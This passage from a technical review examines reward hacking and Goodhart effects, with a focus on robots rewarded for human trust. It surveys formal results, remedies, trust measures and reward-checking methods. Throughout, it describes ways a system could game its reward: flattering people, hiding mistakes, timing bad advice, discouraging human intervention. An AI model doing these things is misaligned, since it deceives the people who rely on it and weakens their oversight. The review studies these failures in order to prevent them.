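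Results can be worse still if the proxy's errors are larger for bad policies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which maximising the measure minimises the goal. This could happen with trust ratings if the robots that do the least useful work spend the most time charming people.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can optimise a proxy with no risk of this kind. They call a true reward and a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

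J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

where J is the expected total reward. Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it alone. If the robot may also act at random, this proxy is hackable too, because it scores cleaning only the attic, half the time, above always cleaning only the kitchen. The first has a proxy score and a true reward of 0.5, while the second has a proxy score of 0 and a true reward of 1.

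Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, when policies can choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Its expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function therefore defines a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward increases with how far its point lies along that direction. If the proxy and the intended reward point in different directions, some small step raises the proxy reward while lowering the intended one. Policies that choose actions at random fill the space between those that don't, so a policy exists at the end of that step.

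Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because that set still allows small changes in every direction. If the designer instead considers a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. A designer choosing among a dozen policies therefore has more room for a safe proxy than one who lets training produce any policy.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if they disagree only slightly, or only about policies that training would never find. It therefore shows that a proxy could mislead training, but not how likely that is.

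### How training turns against the true reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why true reward often rises before it falls. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy's point roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, this also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the point reaches a face, it has to slide along that face, and the new direction can lower the true reward.

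This could happen with trust, as in a made-up example where a robot has three minutes with each person. A unit of careful work takes one minute and a unit of reassuring talk takes half a minute, and each raises the person's trust rating by 1. The designer wants careful work. The robot starts training with neither and increases both equally until it does two units of each and has no time left. After that, it can raise the rating only by replacing a unit of work with two units of talk. It ends with six units of talk and no careful work, and the trust rating has risen from 4 to 6.

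Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, using randomly generated rewards and proxies that differed from those rewards by varying amounts. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased. People don't choose proxies at random, so we can't infer much from this figure about how often human designers go wrong.

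They also derive a rule for when to stop training. The designer supplies θ (theta), the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward, and stops as soon as

gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved < sin θ · (length of the proxy's direction)

At that point the path has bent so far from the proxy's direction that some true reward within the angle θ would start to fall. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and the length is √2, so the threshold is 1. The trust rating rises by 1.41 points per unit of distance before time runs out, and by only 0.45 afterwards. That is below the threshold, so the rule stops training while the robot still does two units of work.

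The rule prevented every fall in the true reward in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. This is because it stops when any possible true reward might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The rule also needs a reliable value of θ, because the guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger.

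### Sudden drops in more capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, is an early systematic study of how capability affects these failures. They trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies and sorted them into three kinds. The table gives their traffic examples, with hypothetical counterparts for robots that work with people.

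| Kind of fault | Traffic example | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: right quantities, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Too small a penalty for contact force |
| Ontological: a different quantity for the same idea | Average speed in place of commuting time | Obedience in place of trust |
| Scope: measuring only part of the domain | Speed measured only near a junction | Trust ratings only from people who kept using the robot |

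Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability, mostly by changing the size of their neural networks. True reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, a self-driving car with a small network learned to merge onto a motorway, which slightly slowed the traffic there. With a larger network, it learned to stop on the slip road. This raised the average speed because most of the cars were on the motorway, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

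This happened even though the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including in the trained agents. Detectors that compared an agent's choices with those of a trusted policy were unreliable, and each performed only slightly better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. Greater capability did not always do harm, though. In Riverraid, larger networks usually scored better on both the proxy and the true reward.

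### Staying close to a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reused three of these simulations to test a remedy. It starts from a reference policy that already behaves acceptably, such as ordinary human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions which that policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to less true reward than the reference policy earns. This standard is easier for a proxy to meet than that of Skalse and colleagues, because the proxy may be very wrong about situations the reference policy never reaches, and a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking if it beats the reference.

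The remedy follows from the definition. Since the correlation holds only near the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise departures from it. They maximise

J_proxy(π) − λ · √χ²

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies depart from those of the reference. For each visit, it takes the ratio of the new frequency to the old one and subtracts 1, then averages over the new policy's visits. The weight λ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty.

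They prove that, with both gains in standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r

If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the policy departs further for the same rise in the proxy, so that χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

Language model training usually penalises the *KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of such a ratio, calculated for the choice of action in each situation. Small differences in action can add up over time. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions but produced very different blood glucose levels.

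The table shows median true reward over five training runs. Scores nearer zero are better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | COVID-19 | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
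| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The χ² penalty prevented hacking in all three simulations. It achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin dosing simulations, but only 11 per cent in the COVID-19 simulation. These results use the best penalty weight for each simulation, and finding that weight requires the true reward, which a designer would not have. Choosing a weight without it is less of a problem because results were good over a fairly wide range of weights.

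Heavy-tailed errors give another reason to avoid the KL penalty. Suppose the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of a run that mistakenly scores 10,000, and training raises this to one in a thousand. The average score rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006, while the χ² divergence is about 1. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy enough tails, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence close to zero.

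A reference policy offers less protection against faults that it already has. The robot arm that Luo and colleagues trained already sometimes opened the wrong drawer, so it could do this more often without moving far from its starting policy. A robot that already flatters some of its users would have the same problem.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking but changes the proxy itself. It proves that the best policy under the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy.

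### Changing the person instead of the robot

Trust adds a difficulty that most safety measures don't have, because it exists in a person's mind. A robot usually increases its distance from someone by moving away, but it can raise their trust either by becoming more reliable or by changing what they believe, for instance by hiding its mistakes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines AI systems that can change how people judge them. In its model, the reward for an action depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes beliefs, preferences and emotions, and which the system's actions can alter. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 once he believes the theories. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, its best policy in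 any run of more than two steps is to make him believe the theories.

A trust term that rewards the current level of trust at every step can create the same incentive. Suppose that by flattering a person, the robot loses 1 point for work not done but raises the person's trust by 0.2 from the next step onwards. With a discount factor of γ, the gain in trust is worth 0.2γ/(1 − γ). This is 0.8 when γ is 0.8, which is less than the point lost, but 19.8 when γ is 0.99. A designer who raises the discount factor to encourage long-term cooperation therefore also strengthens the incentive to flatter.

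A shorter planning horizon would not always solve this. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which increases immediate engagement but erodes users' trust. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will not.

They also compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's judgements should count. Judging by the person's final opinion, as an exit survey does, rewards the robot for anything that improves that opinion. Judging by their initial opinion can lock it in, which would be bad for someone who starts with blind faith in the robot. Each rule either allows undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that doing nothing can be the only acceptable policy.

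Designers can look for such incentives before training. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw the system's decision, its reward and everything relevant in between, with arrows from causes to effects. They prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control something, as a means to reward, exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that thing to the reward. They apply this to a system that recommends posts, where the path runs from posts through users' opinions to clicks. For a robot with a trust term, there are two such paths:

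action → person's trust → trust reward

action → person's trust → reliance → task reward

The second path exists even without a trust term, as in the simulated search mission, where the robot lowered trust to raise its task reward. The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, and they don't distinguish between earning trust through good work and gaining it by deception.

### Ways to remove the incentive

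One response is to keep the trust estimate outside the robot's influence. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. Similarly, a designer could train a fixed model on other people's judgements to predict how far an informed person would trust the robot's behaviour, and use that prediction as the reward. The robot would then have no reason to manipulate the person it is interacting with, but it could still exploit errors in the model, so selecting on a noisy score would remain a problem.

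*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) addresses a related problem, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. When a robot's reward comes from a person's ratings, that process includes the person. The paper describes design principles that remove the agent's incentive to interfere.

Another approach keeps the person in the diagram but doesn't reward the robot for changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) gives the example of a person blocking a short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short path. The redesigned agent's reward is calculated as though the person were still on the path, so it takes the long way round. Applied to trust, this approach would remove the robot's incentive to flatter people, but also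 its incentive to earn their trust by working well. Designers usually add a trust term to create that second incentive.

Designers can avoid that loss by rewarding trustworthiness directly, for example by rewarding correct advice or the admission of mistakes, so that the trust reward no longer depends on the person's opinion. The potential that Guo and colleagues use already amounts to a reward for accuracy. But accuracy needs a proxy too, and a poor one can reward reckless advice that happens to turn out well. A robot could also raise its accuracy by advising only on easy questions. And people may not notice that the robot has become more trustworthy, so their trust may stay too low.

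Even when rewarded for trustworthiness, a robot can still increase its task reward by changing how much a person relies on it. A designer could prevent this by calculating the task reward as though the robot had not changed the person's trust. The robot would then gain nothing by deepening someone's distrust, but it could still gain by giving false advice to a person who already distrusted it.

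## How well trust can be measured

A robot cannot observe how far someone trusts it, so researchers estimate trust by asking people, watching what they do, recording signals from their bodies, or applying a formula to events. The choice of method matters because a robot with a trust term in its reward function learns to raise whichever estimate the designer uses.

| Measure | What it captures | How often a robot can read it | How a robot could raise it without deserving more trust |
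|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The attitude a person reports | After each task or session | Being charming or talkative |
| Behaviour | Reliance | At each decision | Making it awkward to refuse or step in |
| Bodily signals | Arousal, attention, effort | Many times a second | Keeping people calm or bored |
| Running estimate | Trust as a formula predicts it | After each event or time step | Exploiting whatever the formula counts as success |

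### Questionnaires

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) lists three established questionnaires: Muir and Moray's items, a checklist by Jian and colleagues, and Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale. The checklist has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Schaefer's scale has 40 items, or 14 in its short version, which people rate from 0 to 100 per cent. The score is the average rating, after reversing the ratings for items about errors, malfunctions and unresponsiveness.

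Schaefer's 14-item short trust scale includes "communicate with people" and "provide feedback". If a robot chatted more and its ratings on both items rose from 50 to 100 per cent, its trust score would rise by seven points, though it would be no more reliable. None of the 14 items covers honesty. Malle and Ullman's multidimensional measure includes it by scoring moral trust, such as belief in a robot's sincerity, separately from trust in its abilities.

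Researchers often alter these questionnaires. *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (2025), a study of robot faces with 32 participants, replaced "system" with "robot" in the checklist and dropped items that did not seem relevant, including one about security. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated scale. Heron and Lau checked their adapted scales and found that the items in one of them agreed very closely (0.95 out of a maximum of 1), though this does not show that the items measure trust.

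Questionnaires also give too few readings to guide learning. In *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad had 45 people play four card games with a small humanoid robot and fill in Schaefer's short trust scale after each one. Each game lasted seven or eight minutes. The robot in SLAC made a choice every five seconds. At that pace, a robot would make about 90 choices for each trust score, and the score would not show which of them had changed the person's trust.

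### What people do

Behaviour provides a measurement at every decision. A person lets the robot reach for the glass or stops it, and follows its advice or doesn't. But these choices measure reliance, which has causes other than trust, as the evacuation study showed. A robot could also increase reliance by sounding urgent, or by recommending only what people already intend to do.

Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, looked for subtler signs of trust. Fourteen people held a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt that the researchers had described as a hazardous chemical. Each person saw 16 pours, which varied in speed, height and distance, and in each of 15 comparisons chose the motion they trusted more. The researchers trained a program to predict these choices from changes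 in six indicators, including reaction time, attention to the task, head movement and how closely the hand's speed matched the robot's. The program was 84 per cent accurate.

The 84 per cent accuracy probably overstates how well the method works. Campagna and colleagues added 630 artificial comparisons to their 210 real ones, labelled each artificial one by a vote among the five nearest real ones, and appear to have tested the program on the mixture. A program that has seen the real comparisons can easily guess labels derived from them. If three-quarters of the test cases were artificial and the program got 95 per cent of those right, it would need to get only 51 per cent of the real ones right to reach 84 per cent overall.

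The signs also differed between people. Across the group, paying less attention to the task tended to go with preferring the new motion, but for one participant, paying more attention did. A reward based on the group's pattern would get that person's preference wrong. Some indicators also depend on what the robot does. For instance, the robot could match the speed of the person's hand without pouring more accurately.

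### Signals from the body

Sensors can take readings much faster than people can answer questions. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a study of robotic limbs that move close to the wearer's body, recorded skin conductance 100 times a second, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire only after each condition. The study therefore had no measure of trust frequent enough to check against moment-to-moment changes in skin conductance.

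Skin conductance rises with arousal, which could come from fear, effort or excitement. *Modelling and Measuring Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* recorded the brain activity, skin conductance, breathing and eye activity of 50 people as they played a game. Combining these signals may help separate trust from other states, but *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* cautions that the link between bodily states and trust is complex and the signals are hard to interpret.

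Garcia Cardenas and Tapus (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Trust Dynamics Prediction Model for Teleoperated Human-Robot Interaction*, came close to using such signals in a learning robot. Participants steered a robot remotely while a reinforcement learning program used their blink rate, skin conductance, facial temperature and task performance to adapt the guidance they received. The adaptive guidance raised trust and performance. However, the condition with the least feedback lowered trust and raised mental workload, so a change in blink rate or skin conductance could reflect either.

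If a designer treated people's calmness as a sign of trust and rewarded a robot for it, the robot could learn to move so slowly that people stayed calm but stopped paying attention, which would make them less likely to notice a mistake.

### Running estimates

A trust model can give the robot an estimate of trust whenever it needs one. OPTIMo, which Xu and Dudek introduced in 2015, estimates how much a person supervising a robot trusts it. Like the planner in the table-clearing study, it assigns a probability to each possible level of trust. According to *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), OPTIMo uses four kinds of evidence: whether the robot succeeded, whether the person intervened, whether the person says their trust has fallen, stayed the same or risen, and a trust rating from 0 to 1.

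Some models estimate a person's trust from whether they intervene. Suppose low and high trust are equally likely at first, and people intervene 60 per cent of the time when trust is low and 10 per cent when it is high. One intervention then raises the probability of low trust to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86 per cent. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) explains that the main use of such models is to alert the robot when its operator is losing trust, so that it can correct its performance. A robot rewarded for a high trust estimate could instead make it harder to intervene, because fewer interventions would raise the estimate.

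The Beta model described earlier gives a simpler running estimate, from successes and failures alone. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, by Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, extends it to every time step. A person first guides a robot arm through a task, carrying a tile past an obstacle. From these demonstrations, the system learns a reward function that gives each step a score between −1 and 1. Scores above a threshold add to the total for good experience, and the rest add to the total for bad:

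good experience grows by w⁺ · r, and bad experience by w⁻ · e^|r|

where r is the score. The fitted weights were 3.79 for w⁺ and 4.54 for w⁻. If a score of 0.5 counts as a success and −0.5 as a failure, the success adds 1.9 and the failure adds 7.5. Failures therefore weigh much more than the two weights suggest.

Dagdanov and colleagues tested the estimates on one person, a 25-year-old man with technical experience of robots. Over five test runs, the estimate at the end of each run differed from his reported trust by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 12.3 for an older Beta model that updated only once per run. His ratings took only two values, equivalent to 30 and 10 per cent, so a constant guess of 20 per cent would have been off by 10 points, worse than the new method but better than the Beta model. He reported his trust only after each run, so there were no ratings to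 compare with the estimates made during a run, which are the method's main attraction.

Dagdanov and colleagues have not yet used these estimates to control a robot. If a designer used them as a reward, the robot would raise its trust estimates by scoring well on the learned reward function. It would have an incentive to exploit any errors in that function, and the person's actual trust would not affect the estimates until someone refitted the model.

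### The Swansea model

Alzahrani and colleagues at Swansea University propose using their trust model to shape reward functions. The model has three layers: a person's general tendency to trust (dispositional trust), their trust in this robot for this task before they start (situational trust), and what they learn from experience. Trust starts at the average of the first two. Each interaction then moves it a quarter of the way towards the experience score, E, from Alzahrani and Ahmad's Frozen Lake and Battleship simulations. For example, if trust is 0.6 and E is 1, trust rises to 0.7.

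In the card game, the robot advises the person whether to accept an opponent's claim. The published definitions give these values of E for a single decision:

| Person's response | Robot's advice | E at low risk | E at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Follows | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Overrules | Right | −1 | 0 |
| Overrules | Wrong | 0 | 1 |

Wrong advice that the person overrules at a risky moment therefore raises modelled trust as much as right advice does. A robot rewarded for this estimate could save its worst advice for risky moments when people are likely to overrule it. The formula largely measures how well the person decides, which is a poor guide to how much they trust the robot.

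The evidence that the model tracks reported trust is mixed. Alzahrani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between modelled trust and the questionnaire scores of their 45 participants. In another analysis, modelled trust explained only 6.3 per cent of the variation in those scores. That implies a correlation of about 0.25, so the two figures cannot both be right for the same data.

Their other results favour the lower correlation. Given the spread of the two sets of scores, the regression slope can be at most about 0.67 points of modelled trust per questionnaire point. The regression they report with the high correlation has a slope of 0.90, which is impossible. A further analysis gives 0.13, which fits a weak correlation.

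Alzahrani and Ahmad (2025), in *The Architecture of Trust*, tested the model on 25 people who played a card-matching game with a robot in four sessions over two days. The correlation between modelled and reported trust was 0.23. Modelled trust rose from 0.68 to 0.74, while reported trust went from 0.68 to 0.67. Alzahrani and Ahmad suggest that the questionnaire may have missed subtle changes. The model may also have drifted upwards, in which case a robot rewarded for the model's output would have been rewarded for an increase in trust that people did not feel. Alzahrani and Ahmad warn that such models could help to inflate trust, and recommend aiming for calibrated trust.

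### Where the measures disagree

Reported trust and reliance can differ even in a well-run experiment. In the table-clearing study by Chen and colleagues, a reward based on trust ratings would have scored the two robots about equally, while a reward based on interventions would have strongly favoured the one that left the glass until later. Campagna and colleagues, citing a 2025 systematic review of trust measures by Campagna and Rehm, note that surveys given after an interaction miss changes in trust during it and may not reflect how people behave.

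Measures also differ in whether they cover competence, sincerity or both. Law and Scheutz (2019) surveyed experiments from 2018 and 2019 and found that researchers often confused trust in a robot's performance with the kind of trust people place in one another. They were interested in the second kind but lacked objective ways to measure it. A trust term that uses running estimates has a similar limitation, because these estimates depend mainly on performance and miss undiscovered lies, as in the card game.

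Reported trust can also change over repeated sessions. Average trust rose from 0.80 to 0.85 over the four games in the Swansea study with 45 people, a change that a single measurement would have missed. It stayed flat in the study with 25 people, so designers can't assume that trust always grows with familiarity. Even these studies lasted at most two days, whereas someone might live with a robot for years.

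### Measuring calibration

A high trust score can reflect too much trust. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, only 33 per cent of tasks succeeded in the scenario that ended with the highest trust. The paper therefore treats calibration error, the gap between trust and capability, as separate from the level of trust.

If a designer penalises the gap between a person's trust and the robot's abilities, the robot gains no reward from trust beyond what those abilities justify. Flattery can still increase its reward while the person undertrusts it, but not once their trust matches its abilities. The target band in EED Gym lacked this protection because it was based only on people's ratings.

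Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a measure that needs no trust ratings. Their *trust calibration distance* is

T = G − g

where G is the total reward a team would have earned by making the best decision every time, and g is the reward it actually earned. They treat reliance as a proxy for trust, so any shortfall counts as trusting the wrong opinion.

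Suppose a robot advises someone on ten choices between two options, and each right choice earns one point. The robot is right eight times.

| Person | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Score (g) | Distance (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every piece of advice correctly | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Follows everything | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Catches both errors but is too suspicious | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 8 | 2 |
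| Overrules everything | 0 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 2 | 8 |

The second and third people have the same distance, although one trusts the robot too much and the other too little. A designer would need to count the two kinds of mistake separately to know which way to correct them.

Henrique and Santos tested their measure on recorded decisions from people working with AI advice, not with robots. In one set, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in the bowel, and each diagnosis earned 1 point if correct and lost 1 if wrong. The best possible total was 8,619 and they earned 5,979, a distance of 2,640. If they had always followed the AI, they would have earned 6,303, which is a smaller distance. The measure also counts cases in which the doctor and the AI were both wrong, even though trusting either one would not have helped.

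Henrique and Santos also trained three programs to predict the best decision from the case details and the opinions of the doctor and the AI. On the endoscopy data, the best program cut the distance to about 761, but the worst scored lower than the doctors did without AI advice. Nobody used these predictions to make live decisions.

The distance works as a way to assess past decisions, but it adds nothing as a reward term when the task reward is already the team's score. With a weight of w, the composite reward is

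g − w · (G − g) = (1 + w) · g − w · G

If the robot cannot affect which tasks come up, G is fixed, so the best policy maximises g, just as it did without the term. If the robot can influence the tasks, it can shrink the distance by steering the team towards tasks with little to gain.

A penalty on the gap between trust and reliability changes the robot's incentives, but the robot can close the gap either by earning more trust or by becoming less reliable. If someone's trust is 0.5 and the robot is right 90 per cent of the time, it could give wrong advice until it is right only half the time. A designer can prevent this by measuring the robot's ability in a separate test and using that fixed figure in the penalty.

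A test of whether people's trust matches a robot's reliability has to cover each kind of task, because a robot that is reliable with bottles may be unreliable with wine glasses. It also needs many trials. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent, so someone with 60 per cent trust and someone with 90 per cent trust might both be well calibrated. To make trust comparable with the success rate, it would be better to ask people how many of the next ten attempts they expect to succeed, because a trust rating of 70 per cent is not a prediction of seven successes in ten.

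Calibration also depends on finding out who was right. Henrique and Santos assume that the outcome of each decision is known immediately and accurately, and acknowledge that this often isn't so. A home robot that advises someone to see a doctor may have to wait months to learn whether the advice was good.

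## Testing whether a reward tracks the intended trust

A designer can find many faults in a reward function before training by calculating the reward it would give to particular runs. Tests on the trained robot take more work, but they show what behavior a learning algorithm produces from the reward. Both kinds of test need a standard. For a trust term, the standard might be that people's expectations match the robot's success rate in each task, and that they would still trust the robot if they knew everything it had done.

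### Checks by hand

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight checks and applies them to reward functions from 19 publications on self-driving cars. One check compares a car that drives safely until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked. Knox and colleagues could estimate the total reward in both cases for nine reward functions, and in seven of them the car that crashed earned more.

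Another check works out how many crashes a reward function allows. Driving and staying parked earn the same on average when the probability p of a successful trip satisfies

G_parked = p · G_success + (1 − p) · G_crash

where each G is the total reward for that outcome. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. Then p is 5/6, so driving pays as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres.

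None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. The strictest would still favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

Knox and colleagues offer two alternatives to a lenient penalty for designers who worry that a strict one would teach an unskilled car never to move. The designer can start from a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves.

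A designer can also check for shaping terms that have no guarantee, and for loopholes. To test for a loophole, the designer takes a run with some bad behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compares the total rewards of the two runs. For a trust term, the designer could replace one undiscovered lie with the truth. If the run with the lie has the higher total, the reward encourages lying.

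Four more checks give only warnings, and they cover outcomes the reward leaves out, outcomes it counts twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and incomplete published descriptions. Double counting is easy to miss when the reward includes trust. For example, a reward with one term for correct advice and another for trust as calculated by the Beta model counts accuracy twice. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error.

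*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. It also points out that driving is too complex for anyone to check by hand for every undesired behaviour a reward might encourage.

### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended the comparison from two runs to a whole set. People rank the runs, the designer ranks them by total reward, and the *trajectory alignment coefficient* measures how well the rankings agree:

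(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y))

Here P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only on reward, and Y is the number that tie only in people's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Suppose people rank four runs from best to worst as A, B, C, D, and the runs' total rewards give the order A, C, B, D. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree only on B and C, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If B and C had earned the same reward, the coefficient would be 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

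The coefficient counts every pair equally, which can hide a serious mistake. In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, the reward is 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, as above. A car that crashes on one trip in ten earns 4 on average, more than a parked car, although people would presumably rather leave it parked. The other five pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient is again 0.67, even though the reward favours driving a dangerous car over leaving it parked.

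*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) favours the coefficient over testing a trained policy because the coefficient covers all the runs, not only those that earned the most. But a high coefficient doesn't guarantee that the reward will train the robot well, because training maximises total reward. If the worst of 100 runs earns the highest reward and the other 99 are in the right order, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong. The coefficient is 0.96, yet the reward would train the robot towards the worst run. Designers should therefore check the highest-reward runs as well as the coefficient.

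Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning, using the small grid with food and water from Booth and colleagues' study of reward design. Participants studied an expert's ranking of 12 runs and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They chose the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the coefficients. They also rated the work as less demanding with the coefficients.

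The expert's ranking used the task's own score, the number of steps without hunger. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people when the ranking is correct, but a correct ranking is harder to ensure for trust.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights from scratch for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time when the practitioners had seen the coefficient, and 20 per cent when they had not. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups had only six and five people and the results varied widely. Setting the weights was also still slow, taking an average of 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained reward functions directly to maximise a smoothed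 version of the coefficient.

The number of comparisons a designer needs depends on the task. On the food-and-water grid, coefficients from 12 runs (up to 66 pairs) agreed closely with those from 1,200 runs. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of rewards for a racing game, it took about 100 comparisons for the coefficient to become clearly better than chance at predicting which trained agents would be preferred.

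Designers can also build a reward from people's judgements instead of checking it against them afterwards. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, break a task into measurable outcomes, choose some of these as reward terms, and ask people to compare runs until the answers narrow the weights to a small range. The comparisons cannot give honesty a weight if nobody lists it among the outcomes.

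### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer who already has a trusted reward function can compare a new one with it directly. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the best policy, and so does adding a potential-based term when runs never end, so subtracting one function's rewards from the other's would be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both changes.

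1. Collect a sample of steps, each made up of a state s, an action a and a next state s′.
2. Adjust each reward function R at every sampled step, using states S and S′ and an action A drawn at random and independently:

   C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

3. Calculate the correlation ρ (rho) between the two adjusted rewards over the sample.
4. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

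The second step is what removes potential-based terms. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R changes the four parts of the formula by the following amounts, where m is the average potential:

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- −γm + Φ(s)
- −γ²m + γm

These add up to zero, so the adjusted reward is the same with or without the term. The correlation in the third step then does not depend on any change of scale.

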